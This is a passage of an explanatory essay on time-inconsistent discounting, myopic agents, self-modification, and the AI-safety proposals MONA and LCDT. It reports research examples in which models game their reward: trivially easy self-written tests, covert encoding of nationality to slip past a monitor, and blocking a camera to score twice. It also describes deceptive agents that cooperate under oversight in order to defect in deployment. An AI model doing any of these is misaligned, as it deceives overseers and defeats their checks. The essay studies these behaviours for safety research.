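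Any list of weights attached to calendar dates satisfies the condition, however irregular, because each date keeps its weight as the agent gets closer to it. The discount rate therefore need not be constant. Strotz's result covers the special case in which the weights depend only on the delay. A consistent agent may still discount at the wrong rate, but *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) finds that the ability to self-modify does not increase an exponential discounter's losses from having the wrong rate.

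An agent whose plans reverse can end up with no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can take a single reward, which is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent considers only the present step and the next. At the first step it plans to wait and take 2/3. At the second step it plans to wait again and take 3/4, and it goes on waiting forever and gets nothing. An exponential discounter would choose a time to stop and keep to it. This is an extreme case, and Lattimore and Hutter also prove that the loss is small if the agent's weights at different times are close to consistent, so rounding errors in an exponential discount function do little harm.

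### Ten units on day 10 or fifteen on day 12

Suppose a hyperbolic discounter weights each reward by 1/(1 + days of delay). It can have 10 units on day 10 or 15 units on day 12, and it makes the final choice on day 10.

| Day of judgement | 10 units on day 10 | 15 units on day 12 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 15/13 = 1.15 | 15 units |
| Day 7 | 10/4 = 2.5 | 15/6 = 2.5 | Indifferent |
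| Day 8 | 10/3 = 3.33 | 15/5 = 3 | 10 units |
| Day 10 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/3 = 5 | 10 units |

The agent plans to wait for the 15 units, changes its mind after day 7, and takes the 10. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would value the later reward at 1.5 × 0.9² = 1.215 times the earlier one on every day up to day 10, so it would wait.

If the hyperbolic discounter knows on day 0 that it will otherwise take the 10 units, it would pay up to 1.15 − 0.91, or about 0.24 units, that day for a lock that makes it wait. On day 10 it would refuse the same lock even if it were free, because it would then value waiting at 5 units less than taking the 10 units.

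If the lock is already in place on day 10, the agent would pay up to 5 units to remove it. A trader could sell it the lock for 0.2 on day 0 and the key for 4 on day 10. The agent would end up with the 10 units it would have taken anyway, minus both payments. An agent that foresaw this would not buy the lock. The day-0 agent would do better to change its own weights, because its successor would then not want the key.

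### Weights pinned to the calendar

Under the rule of present standards, the day-0 agent ranks possible successors by its day-0 weights. The highest-ranked successor is one that keeps using those weights. That successor gives a reward on day t the weight 1/(1 + t), whatever the current day is. On day 10 it still compares 0.91 with 1.15, so it waits.

*A hypothesis concerning discounting*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a hyperbolic discounter with perfect control over its own code would fix its discount curve to one point in time, and that its discounting would then flatten over the rest of its life. Another LessWrong essay, *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, describes freezing the reward in this way as the most obvious fix for an agent whose short-term wants keep interrupting its long-term plans.

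The successor satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition, so it never reverses its plans, but it has not become an exponential discounter. On day 100 it gives that day a weight of 1/101 and the next day 1/102, so it would give up 1 unit on day 100 for about 1.01 units on day 101. The unmodified agent would want 2 units. The successor's premium for waiting a day shrinks as time passes, whereas an exponential discounter would always demand the same premium.

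The successor is still impatient at the start. Suppose it can choose each day between 10 units immediately and 15 units two days later. It takes the 10 on days 0, 1 and 2, is indifferent on day 3, and waits from day 4 onwards. Strotz noticed that people who decide to save more or stop smoking tend to plan to start next month or after the weekend. A self-modifying agent would also plan to start later, and its successor would carry out the plan.

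How the successor discounts depends on the agent's original discount curve. Many economists use a simpler model of impatience, the quasi-hyperbolic function, which *Four days later in Cincinnati* traces to Phelps and Pollak (1968). An immediate reward has weight 1, and a reward after n days has weight βδⁿ, where β is a single penalty for any delay. If an agent fixes these weights to calendar dates on day 0, day 1 has βδ times the weight of day 0, and each later day has δ times the weight of the day before. The successor therefore discounts exponentially from day 1.

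The date of the rewrite also matters. An agent that first gets the chance to rewrite itself on day 8 already prefers the 10 units, so its successor will take them. Son-of-CDT likewise keeps the standpoint that the CDT agent had when it rewrote itself.

A subagent keeps the weights its maker had when building it. Suppose that on day 0 the agent leaves itself unmodified but builds a subagent with day-0 weights and puts it in charge of the choice. On day 10 the subagent will wait for the 15 units, while its maker would give up as many as 5 units to make it take the 10. A second subagent, built on day 10, would also prefer the 10 units. Delegating the choice therefore solves the day-0 agent's problem only if the agent cannot interfere later.

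This kind of rewrite may correct a mistake, or it may just let one day's preferences rule all the later ones. Strotz saw nothing obviously irrational in a person's preferences conflicting over time, provided the person takes the conflict into account. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the money until he dies and the next one takes over. Each can try to bind his successors, and no neutral standard shows whose wishes should count. Strotz tentatively suggested that society should let people bind themselves only a couple of years or more in advance, because they judge fairly between two distant dates. The day-0 agent has no reason to accept such a limit, so it will include its present impatience in the new weights, although most of the effect wears off within days.

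### Foreseeing the reversal

So far the agent has known that it would change its mind. Economists call an agent that foresees its reversals sophisticated, and one that expects to follow its present plan naive. On day 0, a naive agent believes that it will wait until day 12, so it values staying as it is at 1.15. It also values the rewrite at 1.15, minus anything it must give up to make the change, so it sees nothing to gain. On day 10 it takes the 10 units. Its discounting persists because it wrongly believed that it would wait.

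That belief may not last. Strotz thought that people who keep abandoning their plans may learn to distrust themselves. An agent that can read its own code could foresee the reversal sooner, by using its discount function to calculate what it will choose on day 10. Self-modifying agents therefore seem likely to be sophisticated, though an agent with access to its code may not think to check.

Strotz described two strategies for people who foresee that they will reverse their plans. One is precommitment, in which they bind themselves now to a later action. Strotz himself chose to receive his salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, although he gave up interest by doing so. The other is "consistent planning", in which people choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out.

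Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which these strategies lead to different results. At the first step, an agent can take an outcome worth 8 by its present weights, or it can continue. If it continues, it will choose at the second step between outcomes that its first-step weights value at 9 and 5. By then its weights will have changed, and it will choose the one worth 5 by its first-step weights. A naive agent continues, hoping to get 9, and gets 5. A sophisticated agent that cannot bind itself takes the 8. If it could rewrite itself at the first step, it would continue and get 9, so it should be willing to give up anything less than 1 unit of present value for the rewrite.

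Consistent planning can allow more than one plan. In the game with the growing reward, Lattimore and Hutter find two patterns of behaviour that the agent would never want to depart from. It can plan to stop at every odd-numbered step and get 1/2 immediately, or plan to stop at every even-numbered step and get 2/3 at the second step. The agent keeps to either pattern because, at any step where it is supposed to stop, it expects that if it continued, the reward would come too late for it to care about. Lattimore and Hutter consider this ambiguity another reason to avoid inconsistent discounting.

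Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often. He answered that they don't know what they will want or what opportunities will arise, so they also pay to keep their options open. This uncertainty is a weaker objection to changing one's weights than to locking away an option. If the payer went bankrupt on day 9 and cancelled the 15 units, an agent that had locked away the 10 would get nothing, but the successor with pinned weights would take the 10.

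### Bank clients who could lock up their savings

People cannot edit their discount functions, but they can sometimes restrict their own future choices. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested who would want to do this in a randomised experiment with a rural bank in the Philippines. They asked 1,777 existing or former clients to choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one in a month. About fifteen minutes later, they asked about the same sums in six and seven months. Somewhat more than a quarter of the clients were less patient about the near choice than about the distant one, as a hyperbolic discounter would be. About a fifth were more patient about the near choice.

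The researchers then offered a new savings account to 710 randomly selected clients. Clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, except in emergencies. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so its only advantage was the restriction. A second group received a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts, and a control group received no visit.

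Of the 710 clients, 202 (28.4%) opened the account. Women who had shown the hyperbolic pattern were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open it than other women, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level. For men the difference was 4.6 points and not statistically significant, even though the pattern was nearly as common among men (25%) as among women (29%). Inconsistency in the opposite direction did not predict who opened an account.

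This fits the idea that people seek a lock when they foresee a reversal, not merely when they are prone to one. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that women in the region, who usually manage the household's money, may be more aware of the problem and more motivated to solve it, but they had no good measure of this awareness. Some of the women may also have wanted to protect their savings from other people. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with little bargaining power bought more goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when they were offered such an account. However, Ashraf and colleagues found that single women were, if anything, more likely than married women to open one. This counts against the explanation, although many single women live with relatives who may also make demands on their money.

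After a year, average savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients who received the offer than in the control group. That difference was about 82% of what they had saved before the experiment, but it too was significant only at the 10% level. The average increase was not significantly larger than in the group that received only encouragement. However, clients who received the offer were 6.4 percentage points more likely than that group to increase their savings by over a fifth, and this difference was statistically clearer.

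Half of the new accounts never held more than the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos. The account blocked withdrawals but did not require further deposits, and only two of the 202 clients chose automatic transfers, partly because many rarely used the accounts the money would have come from. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that some clients were "partially naïve", meaning that they knew themselves well enough to sign up but did not foresee that they would also put off making deposits.

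## An agent that cares only about the near future

Unlike a hyperbolic discounter, which gives some weight to every future reward, an agent with a short horizon gives no weight to anything after a nearby point, such as midnight tonight. People call this agent short-sighted, and they also use the term for an agent that cares about the distant future but can plan only a few steps ahead. These two short-sighted agents can behave the same way for years, but they respond differently when someone offers to improve them.

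### Not caring about tomorrow, and not being able to plan for it

Imagine two stamp makers that each make 5 stamps a day by hand. Either could instead spend today building a press, and make no stamps today but 20 a day from tomorrow. Neither builds the press, for different reasons. The one-day maker cares only about stamps made before midnight. The poor planner cares equally about every stamp it will ever make, but it can calculate the effects of its actions only up to midnight.

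Now someone offers both agents a free patch that lets them calculate ten days ahead. With the patch, the poor planner would find that the press yields 180 stamps in ten days, instead of 50 by hand. It wants the extra stamps, so it has a reason to install the patch. The one-day maker would find the same thing but keep working by hand, because building the press would mean making 5 fewer stamps today. It may already have known about the press. It has no reason to install the patch, or to accept a rewrite that would make it care about tomorrow.

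The poor planner may still fail to see the value of the patch. If it evaluates the patch with its existing planner, the calculation stops at midnight and shows no gain. If installation took an hour, the patch would look like a loss. The agent needs other evidence, such as records showing that makers who plan further ahead end up with more stamps. Krueger suspected that self-improvement has this kind of limit. Planning further ahead also takes computing time, so even a well-informed agent will stop extending its planner once the extra stamps are no longer worth the extra computing time.

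Limited planning is irrational by the standard that an agent's acts should serve its preferences, but indifference to the far future is not, because that indifference is one of the agent's preferences. In *Partial Agency*, an essay on agents that ignore some of the ways they could influence the world, Demski (2019) remarks that a short horizon may be just a preference about time. Such a preference is irrational only by a more demanding standard, which says an agent should give weight to its whole existence.

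A short horizon can still make an agent's plans inconsistent if the horizon moves forward with time. That is why Lattimore and Hutter's agent, with its two-step window, waited forever for a growing reward. If it could rewrite itself at the first step, it would become consistent but no more far-sighted. It would fix its weights on the first two steps, so its successor would take the reward at the second step and then care about nothing that happened afterwards.

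The one-day maker doesn't have this conflict. Its horizon also moves, since tomorrow it will care about tomorrow's stamps, but today it doesn't care what it will do then. It would give up nothing to bind its later self, and it doesn't change its horizon, which is consistent with Hibbard's result that an agent keeps its discounting.

### The stamp maker builds a subagent

Suppose the one-day maker can build a subagent to make stamps. The subagent would make 8 stamps by midnight and then keep turning more and more of the world's paper into stamps indefinitely. The maker could add a rule that shuts the subagent down at midnight, but writing the rule would take a few minutes and reduce the day's total by 0.1 stamp. The maker could also build a subagent that cares equally about every day and therefore starts by building a factory.

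| Option | Stamps by midnight | After midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Work by hand | 5 | The maker starts a new day |
| Subagent without a stopping rule | 8 | Makes stamps indefinitely |
| Subagent with a stopping rule | 7.9 | Stops |
| Subagent that builds a factory first | 0 | Makes far more stamps |

Under the rule of present standards, the maker ranks these options by the middle column alone, so it builds the subagent without the stopping rule. It may be able to predict everything the subagent will do over the next century, including dismantling the maker for parts at one minute past midnight, but these predictions don't affect its choice. If the maker lost no stamps by including the stopping rule, it would be indifferent to including it. If including the rule means losing 0.1 stamp, or any other positive amount, the maker leaves it out.

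Adding a stopping rule to a subagent's goal may take extra work. *Non-myopia stories* (2023), an essay that collects arguments for why an AI system might start to care about the long term, points out that "maximise stamps indefinitely" is a simpler goal than "maximise stamps until 11:59 pm today", because it doesn't have to specify a duration. The essay makes this point about the goals that training might favour, but an agent writing a goal for its subagent would also have to specify any deadline.

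The maker does care how the subagent behaves before midnight, so it rejects the design that starts with a factory. The subagent has to put today's stamps first until midnight, but after that it can have any time horizon.

The maker may regret the result the next day. Suppose the subagent spends that whole day using the maker's paper to build a factory. The maker could have made 5 stamps with that paper, so it would give up anything less than 5 stamps to get it back. But when it built the subagent the day before, it had no reason to build one that would return the paper.

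The maker is equally careless about its own future goals. If a dealer offers it one stamp today in return for accepting a rewrite that will make it care about the distant future from midnight onwards, it agrees. Unlike the archive program, it has a reason to protect its goal only until midnight. Its short horizon is therefore reflectively stable only in a weak sense, since the maker has no reason to remove it but would give it up for a very small gain today.

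The AI safety essay *Open Problems with Myopia* describes the hope that an agent which never gives up anything now for a later benefit would have no incentive to deceive its designers during training. The stamp maker never makes that trade, but it still builds a dangerous subagent because the subagent also makes the most stamps today.

### How a short-horizon agent can act for the future

An agent with a short horizon can still do things that benefit its later selves, most simply through trade. *Non-myopia stories* describes a stamp collector that gets a reward at the end of each day for the stamps it collected that day. If someone offers it stamps today in return for a guaranteed payment tomorrow, the collector might arrange for money to reach its account in time. This works under CDT because arranging the payment causes the person to hand over the stamps. If the collector can rewrite itself,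 it could also bind tomorrow's collector to work all day for that person, and it would do so for a single stamp today.

Successive collectors can also cooperate without any contact. Today's collector might reason that yesterday's was very similar to it and probably made a similar decision. If it acts to increase tomorrow's stamps, that is evidence that yesterday's collector acted to increase today's. This reasoning requires EDT, FDT or UDT, because today's collector cannot cause yesterday's decision.

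A game from *Open Problems with Myopia* shows what is at stake. An agent can press a button that gives it +1 in the current round and −10 in the next. If it presses in every round, it gets 1 − 10 = −9 in each round after the first. If it never presses, it gets 0. A CDT agent that cares only about the current round takes the previous round's choice as fixed, so it presses and gains 1. For an EDT agent, let m be the probability that the choice in the previous round was the same as its present one. Then

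- press: 1 − 10m
- refrain: −10(1 − m)

It refrains if m is greater than 0.55. An FDT agent also refrains if it knows that the same procedure made the earlier choice, because the procedure's output determines both choices.

The agent in the first round has no predecessor, so it loses 1 by refraining and gains nothing. An EDT agent that knew it was in the first round would press. An agent that knew it was in the second round could work this out and would expect to lose 10 whatever it did, so it would press too, and the same reasoning would apply in each later round. Cooperation among EDT agents therefore seems to depend on uncertainty about which round it is. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that the first collector may take part because it thinks there might have been earlier ones. If choices in neighbouring rounds always match, an EDT agent refrains unless it is more than 90% sure that it is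 in the first round. A UDT agent doesn't need this uncertainty when it chooses, provided it evaluates its policy from a standpoint where it could turn out to be in any round.

A CDT agent that cares only about the current round would not rewrite itself to join in. The rewrite could not affect the previous round, and the agent gives no weight to the benefit in the next one. The CDT agent that was about to face its copy did rewrite itself, but it cared about the later game. An agent with a short horizon can therefore keep a decision rule that it would replace if its horizon were longer. It would still rewrite itself for a benefit that arrived soon enough, for instance if a predictor were going to read its code this morning and pay it this afternoon.

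### Not knowing which agent one is

An agent may also act for the future because it doesn't know where in time it is. *Open Problems with Myopia* changes the button so that pressing it takes 10 from every agent in a round after the 1,000th. If the agent assigns probability q to being in one of those rounds, pressing is worth 1 − 10q to it, so it refrains if q is above 10%. CDT is enough for this result, because if the agent is in one of those rounds, pressing the button would cause its own loss.

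The essay illustrates the same effect with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Alice and Bob each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), with these payoffs, Alice's first:

| | Bob: C | Bob: D |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: C | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alice: D | 2, −1 | −1, −1 |

Alice does better by defecting if Bob cooperates, and equally well either way if he defects. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that their actions are swapped, so that they get the rewards they would have got if each had done what the other tried to do. Each cell then becomes the average of the two players' payoffs:

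| | Bob: C | Bob: D |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: C | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Alice: D | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 |

Alice now does better by cooperating whatever Bob does, since 1 is more than 0.5 and 0.5 is more than −1. She doesn't need to care about Bob or think that his choice correlates with hers, so a selfish CDT agent cooperates. With these payoffs, the same is true whenever the chance of a swap is more than one in three. The essay compares the effect to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people choose fair rules because they don't know what position in society they will have.

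Alice and Bob play at the same time, so their game is only an analogy for an agent that might be in any of several rounds. A self-modifying agent would often want to remove its uncertainty about which round it is in. Suppose the agent with the second button thinks there is a 20% chance that it is past round 1,000. It refrains and gains nothing. If it could look at a clock first, it would press in the 80% of cases where pressing is harmless to it, for an expected gain of 0.8. A CDT agent would therefore give up as much as 0.8 to see the clock, and once it knew the time, it might stop acting for the future.

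*Open Problems with Myopia* treats this apparent far-sightedness as a problem, because an agent that cooperates with its later selves could also deceive its designers to benefit those later selves. It sketches a "dumb decision theory" to rule this out. An agent following the theory would always defect against its copies, break any deals based on correlation, never doubt which agent it is, and never pay for the sake of a situation it already knows to be unreal. It would also never turn itself into an agent that decides differently, or build one. CDT meets most of these requirements but fails the last, since a CDT agent that expects to meet predictors rewrites itself. One commenter thought that training could reward most of these behaviors, but that the ban on self-modification would be hard to guarantee, because long-term values seem likely to prevail as an agent keeps reasoning. LCDT, a later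 attempt at a short-sighted decision theory, has the agent assume that it cannot influence other agents.

### Pressure towards a longer horizon

Demski treats short horizons as one case of "partial agency". A partial agent pursues its aims through some channels of influence and ignores others that would also work, whereas a full agent would use every channel. The one-day maker ignores its influence on tomorrow, and a CDT agent ignores its non-causal links. Demski had tended to assume that agents would become full agents in the long run, because each neglected channel is a missed opportunity. But he noticed that partial agents are everywhere and tried to explain why.

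His explanation is based on how neural networks learn. Suppose a predictive network could answer one question slightly worse in order to make the next question much easier. Training would weaken the parts of the network that caused the worse answer, then strengthen whichever parts answered the easy question well, including many that had done nothing to make it easy. The parts that caused the worse answer would tend to lose influence, so the network would usually not learn to manipulate its questions.

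In *Partial Agency*, Demski insisted that he was not conjecturing that all learning algorithms produce partial agents. Soon afterwards he made a similar conjecture, that no learning system can bring an agent to full agency, where it eventually learns to make every change that would benefit it at some times and harm it at none. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, he sketched how this might follow from the premises that learning to act always requires a model that predicts which actions lead to which rewards, and that having such a model always makes an agent short-sighted in some way. He added that he did not believe this with high probability.

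A commenter then pointed to policy-gradient methods, which don't predict the effects of actions. They strengthen all the actions that came before a reward and rely on repetition to average out the mistakes. Demski conceded that this looked like a plausible counterexample and revised the essay to discuss it. In the revised version, he still suggests that these methods work only if the agent gets into the same situations repeatedly.

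Another reason Demski gave to doubt the conjecture is that systems will often modify themselves to become more consistent over time. But becoming more consistent doesn't necessarily lengthen an agent's horizon. The agent with the two-step window would pin its weights, which would make its horizon consistent but no longer than before. The one-day maker has no conflict between today's plans and tomorrow's to fix. Self-modification therefore seems unlikely to turn either of them into a full agent.

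Selection from outside is more likely than self-modification to make such an agent act for the longer term. *Non-myopia stories* imagines 100 stamp collectors that learn from daily rewards, while an outer process replaces the 50 worst performers with copies of the 50 best every 50 days. Collectors that invest in later days will make more stamps over the whole period, so the outer process favours them even though the daily rewards don't. The essay reports that Krueger and colleagues have shown this effect in experiments, where adding an outer loop sometimes produced behaviour aimed beyond the current episode. This fits Krueger's suggestion that selection could take AI systems past limits that they would never cross through self-improvement.

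### Training for a short horizon with MONA

Engineers can also try to create a short horizon deliberately. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour leads to high reward, and it normally counts rewards that arrive many steps after an action. A system can then learn a multi-step "reward hack", a plan that scores well but that its designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method meant to prevent this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

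MONA trains an agent to choose the action that maximises r^I + r^A at the current step, where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval of an overseer who estimates how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps don't count. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that look sensible to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from the present step to the end of the task. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. They describe it as indifferent to its own later results, as the one-day maker is. A MONA agent may still try to mislead the overseer about the present step.

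They compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In the first, a version of Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

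In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in its wording, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality. The monitor that penalised mentions of nationality may not have caused the ordinary model's behaviour, because the model did much the same in a run where the researchers had accidentally rewarded such mentions.

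The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera with one box so that they could score with both, but an agent that optimised over one step did not. When the approval was less accurate, the agent had to optimise over more steps to complete the task, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

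The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based the approval on the decisions a fixed model made from the agent's summaries. The agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the fixed model responded to the signal, so the reward hack returned even though the agent was optimising only one step.

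None of these experiments let an agent rewrite itself or build a subagent, so they bear on self-modification only indirectly. If the one-day maker were a MONA agent, it would count the overseer's approval along with its stamps. If the overseer deducted the equivalent of 0.2 stamps for leaving out the stopping rule, the value of that design would fall from 8 to 7.8, and the maker would choose the design with the rule, worth 7.9. Because the maker has a short horizon, a small penalty is enough to change its choice, but the overseer has to notice that the rule is missing and understand why it matters.

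The method may also fail to produce an agent with a short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes reinforcement learning's incentive for multi-step reward hacks but does not guarantee that the trained agent will never attempt one. *Open Problems with Myopia* likewise distinguishes short-sighted training from short-sighted thinking. If an agent trained this way still cared about the distant future, it would have the usual reasons to protect its goals from later changes, including further training.

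## An agent built to assume that it cannot influence other agents

A short horizon did not stop the one-day stamp maker from building a dangerous subagent, and designers also have to guess how long the horizon should be. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) proposes a different restriction. An LCDT ("Lonely CDT") agent can plan for the distant future, but when it chooses an act, it ignores any effect of the act on the decisions of other agents, including its own later selves.

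Shimi and Hubinger wanted to rule out deception. An AI system that behaves well under supervision so that it can misbehave later relies on its good behaviour to get its overseers to let it continue and to give its later self that opportunity. An LCDT agent ignores both effects when choosing how to act. This is irrational by the standard of ordinary CDT, which takes such causal effects into account.

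### How the rule works

An LCDT agent starts with a causal graph, in which each node is something that can vary and an arrow means that one node directly affects another. The graph has to mark which nodes are agents' decisions. The agent then does three things:

1. It traces every path from its present decision to any other decision, including its own later ones, and removes the last arrow in each path.
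2. It fills the gap with a fixed prior, which is a set of probabilities for what it will do now. It works out how the other agent would behave on average, given that prior.
3. It chooses the act with the highest expected value in the altered graph, as a CDT agent would.

Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points if its parcel is indoors by evening, and a guard decides whether to open the door. If the robot rings the bell, it loses 1 point and the guard opens with 90% probability. If it waits, the guard opens with 10% probability. A CDT robot values ringing at 9 − 1 = 8 and waiting at 1, so it rings. Suppose an LCDT robot's prior gives a 50% chance that it rings. It expects the guard to open with 50% probability whatever it does, so it values ringing at 5 − 1 = 4 and waiting at 5, and it waits. A different prior would change both values equally, so ringing would still look worse by 1 point.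 Shimi and Hubinger accept this limitation and say that an LCDT agent cannot even ask a human to open a door.

The robot knows that guards respond to bells. It removes the causal arrows only while it is deciding, and they remain in the full world model it uses for learning. In the discussion under the essay, Hubinger stressed that the agent should be aware of these causal chains but not care about them.

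One of the essay's tests shows what the restriction is meant to achieve. An agent goes through training rounds, which an overseer checks, and then unchecked deployment rounds, without being able to tell which kind it is in. Defecting in training earns 1 point and ends the game, while defecting in deployment earns 4. Cooperating moves the agent on to the next round, and cooperating in the last round earns nothing. With one round of each kind, an agent that cooperates with probability p expects (1 − p) + 4p(1 − p) points. The best policy is to cooperate with probability 3/8, which earns about 1.56 points on average, compared with 1 for always defecting. An LCDT agent always defects. It assumes that its action makes no difference in training, because any effect would go through the overseer, and it sees that defecting scores higher in deployment. Its designers therefore see the bad behaviour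 during training and can correct it.

### The self-modification test

Shimi and Hubinger also wanted an agent that would not rewrite itself to escape the restriction. Their simplest test of this is a game of imitation. A human chooses action *a* with probability 1/4 and action *b* with probability 3/4. The agent chooses *a* or *b* too, and gets 1 point if it matches the human. Before choosing, it can replace the algorithm that will make the choice. Shimi and Hubinger want it to keep the algorithm and choose *b*.

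A rewrite could affect the score only through the agent's later choice, which is a decision node. The agent removes the arrow leading to that node, so every rewrite looks equally good to it. Shimi and Hubinger write that the agent "doesn't see the point in self-modifying", and they assume that it will then do nothing because that takes the least effort.

The agent therefore has no positive reason to keep its restriction. Suppose its prior gives a 90% chance that it will later choose *b*. It values every rewrite at 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, plus or minus any side effects that don't go through a decision, such as the electricity the rewrite uses or the memory it frees.

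| Option | Actual expected score | Score the LCDT agent expects |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the algorithm alone | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Switch to CDT, at a cost of 0.001 | 0.749 | 0.699 |
| Switch to CDT, with a side benefit of 0.001 | 0.751 | 0.701 |
| Always choose *a*, with a side benefit of 0.002 | 0.252 | 0.702 |

The agent takes the last option, even though it will then lose most of the games. If only the first two options were available, it would keep LCDT, but just to save 0.001. Its restriction is reflectively stable in the same weak sense as the one-day maker's short horizon.

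Hubinger made the stronger claim in the discussion that an agent that starts using LCDT should never stop, because it can never believe that a self-modification will do anything. This is right about effects that go through the agent's later decisions, but a rewrite also has physical effects on the machine that carries it out. The agent also takes into account a payment for accepting the rewrite if a simple machine pays it automatically, but not if a person decides whether to pay, because the agent assumes that it can't influence that person's decision.

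An ordinary CDT agent, which does foresee its effects on its later self, also passes the imitation test, because it expects its later self to choose *b* anyway. CDT and LCDT agents behave differently when they have to imitate their own internal model of a human who consults simulated copies of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on (an arrangement called HCH). In this test, an agent that rewrites itself can also alter the simulated humans. A CDT agent would make them always choose the same action, to make them easier to match. An LCDT agent sees no benefit in this, because the simulated humans' choices are decision nodes, which it assumes it cannot influence.

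Letting the agent look even one decision ahead seems to undo the protection. Shimi and Hubinger considered a variant, LCDT[N], that removes the arrows only after a path has passed through N decisions. They found that with N = 1, the agent rewrites itself in every test where it can, except simple imitation.

### Building a subagent

Suppose an LCDT agent wants as many stamps as possible and could build a machine that would work out for itself how to make 1,000 of them. Building the machine would use enough paper for 2 stamps. Before it is built, the machine is only a pile of parts, and the agent can see that it is able to assemble them. But the causal graph also includes the future, so the agent's choice depends on how the graph marks the machine's later behaviour.

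If the graph marks the machine's behaviour as decisions, the agent removes the arrow from the assembled parts to those decisions. With a 50% prior on building the machine, the agent expects 500 stamps from it whether or not it gets built, so building looks like a loss of 2 stamps. The agent would build the machine if assembling it happened to produce 3 stamps as test prints. It would also choose between designs by their test prints alone, and would leave out a stopping rule to save a scrap of paper.

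If the graph shows the machine as ordinary equipment, the agent counts all 1,000 stamps and builds the machine. It then has the same reasons as a CDT agent to make the machine effective, and it restricts the machine only if doing so produces more stamps.

It isn't obvious which systems should be marked as agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) treats a system as an agent if it would change its behaviour when its actions had different effects. If somebody changed a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would not adapt, so it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. By the same reasoning, the paper counts a reinforcement-learning system's training process as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy it produces.

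On the narrower reading, an LCDT agent could build a machine with a fixed policy and take into account everything the machine would do. On the wider reading, the machine's creation process includes the LCDT agent's present choice, and the rule doesn't specify which arrow to remove. Joe Collman, a commenter on the LCDT essay, pointed out that an LCDT agent might also create agents as a side effect. He thought that an agent completely indifferent to influencing other agents could not reliably avoid creating them.

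### What the agent misjudges

Collman's main objection was that almost everything an agent does changes what other agents can do. Suppose an LCDT agent burns somebody's kite. It can be almost certain that the kite is gone and still expect, based on its prior, that the owner will probably keep flying it. Collman thought an agent that avoided this contradiction would have to conclude that its acts have no effects at all. Hubinger was willing to accept the contradiction because it arises only when the agent is deciding and doesn't affect what it learns.

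The same error can lead the agent to destroy itself. Collman suggested that it might delete itself to free disk space, since it assumes that its later self will produce the same output anyway. More generally, it would accept any amount of harm that comes about through other agents' decisions in return for a tiny gain that doesn't depend on them. Hubinger replied that this was fine, because the agent would do it in training, where its designers could notice and correct it. He proposed giving the agent the sole aim of matching HCH's output. HCH would not delete itself, so deletion would count directly as a mismatch. This solves the deletion problem, but it gives up on LCDT as a rule for an agent that acts freely in the world.

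Learning is also difficult for an LCDT agent. The CDT agent that was unsure which round it was in would give up as much as 0.8 to see a clock, but an LCDT agent would give up nothing, because the information could help it only through a later decision. Another commenter worried that a capable agent needs to gather knowledge and think in several steps, each of which helps the next. An agent whose prior is that it will do nothing from now on won't start, but one whose prior is that it will go on deciding much as it does now can take the first step of a long plan, such as starting a paperclip factory, and expect its later selves to continue. Shimi agreed and admitted that he didn't know where the prior should come from. He and Hubinger expected LCDT agents to be useful mainly as simulators. They also claimed that learning happens separately from deciding. That may be workable, but some other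 process then has to build the agent's model of the world, and LCDT's restriction doesn't apply to that process.

To imitate HCH efficiently, an LCDT agent has to adjust its own simulation, and Collman argued that some parts of an accurate simulation will count as agents. The LCDT agent ignores any effect an adjustment has through those parts, so it would misjudge which adjustments help. Hubinger conceded that this was a real concern. He suggested that the agent would try to simulate HCH without internal agents, which might be safer but might be impossible to do efficiently. Collman doubted that such a simulation was possible even in principle, because anything that reproduces an agent's behaviour should pass a good test for being an agent.

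### Which nodes the graph marks

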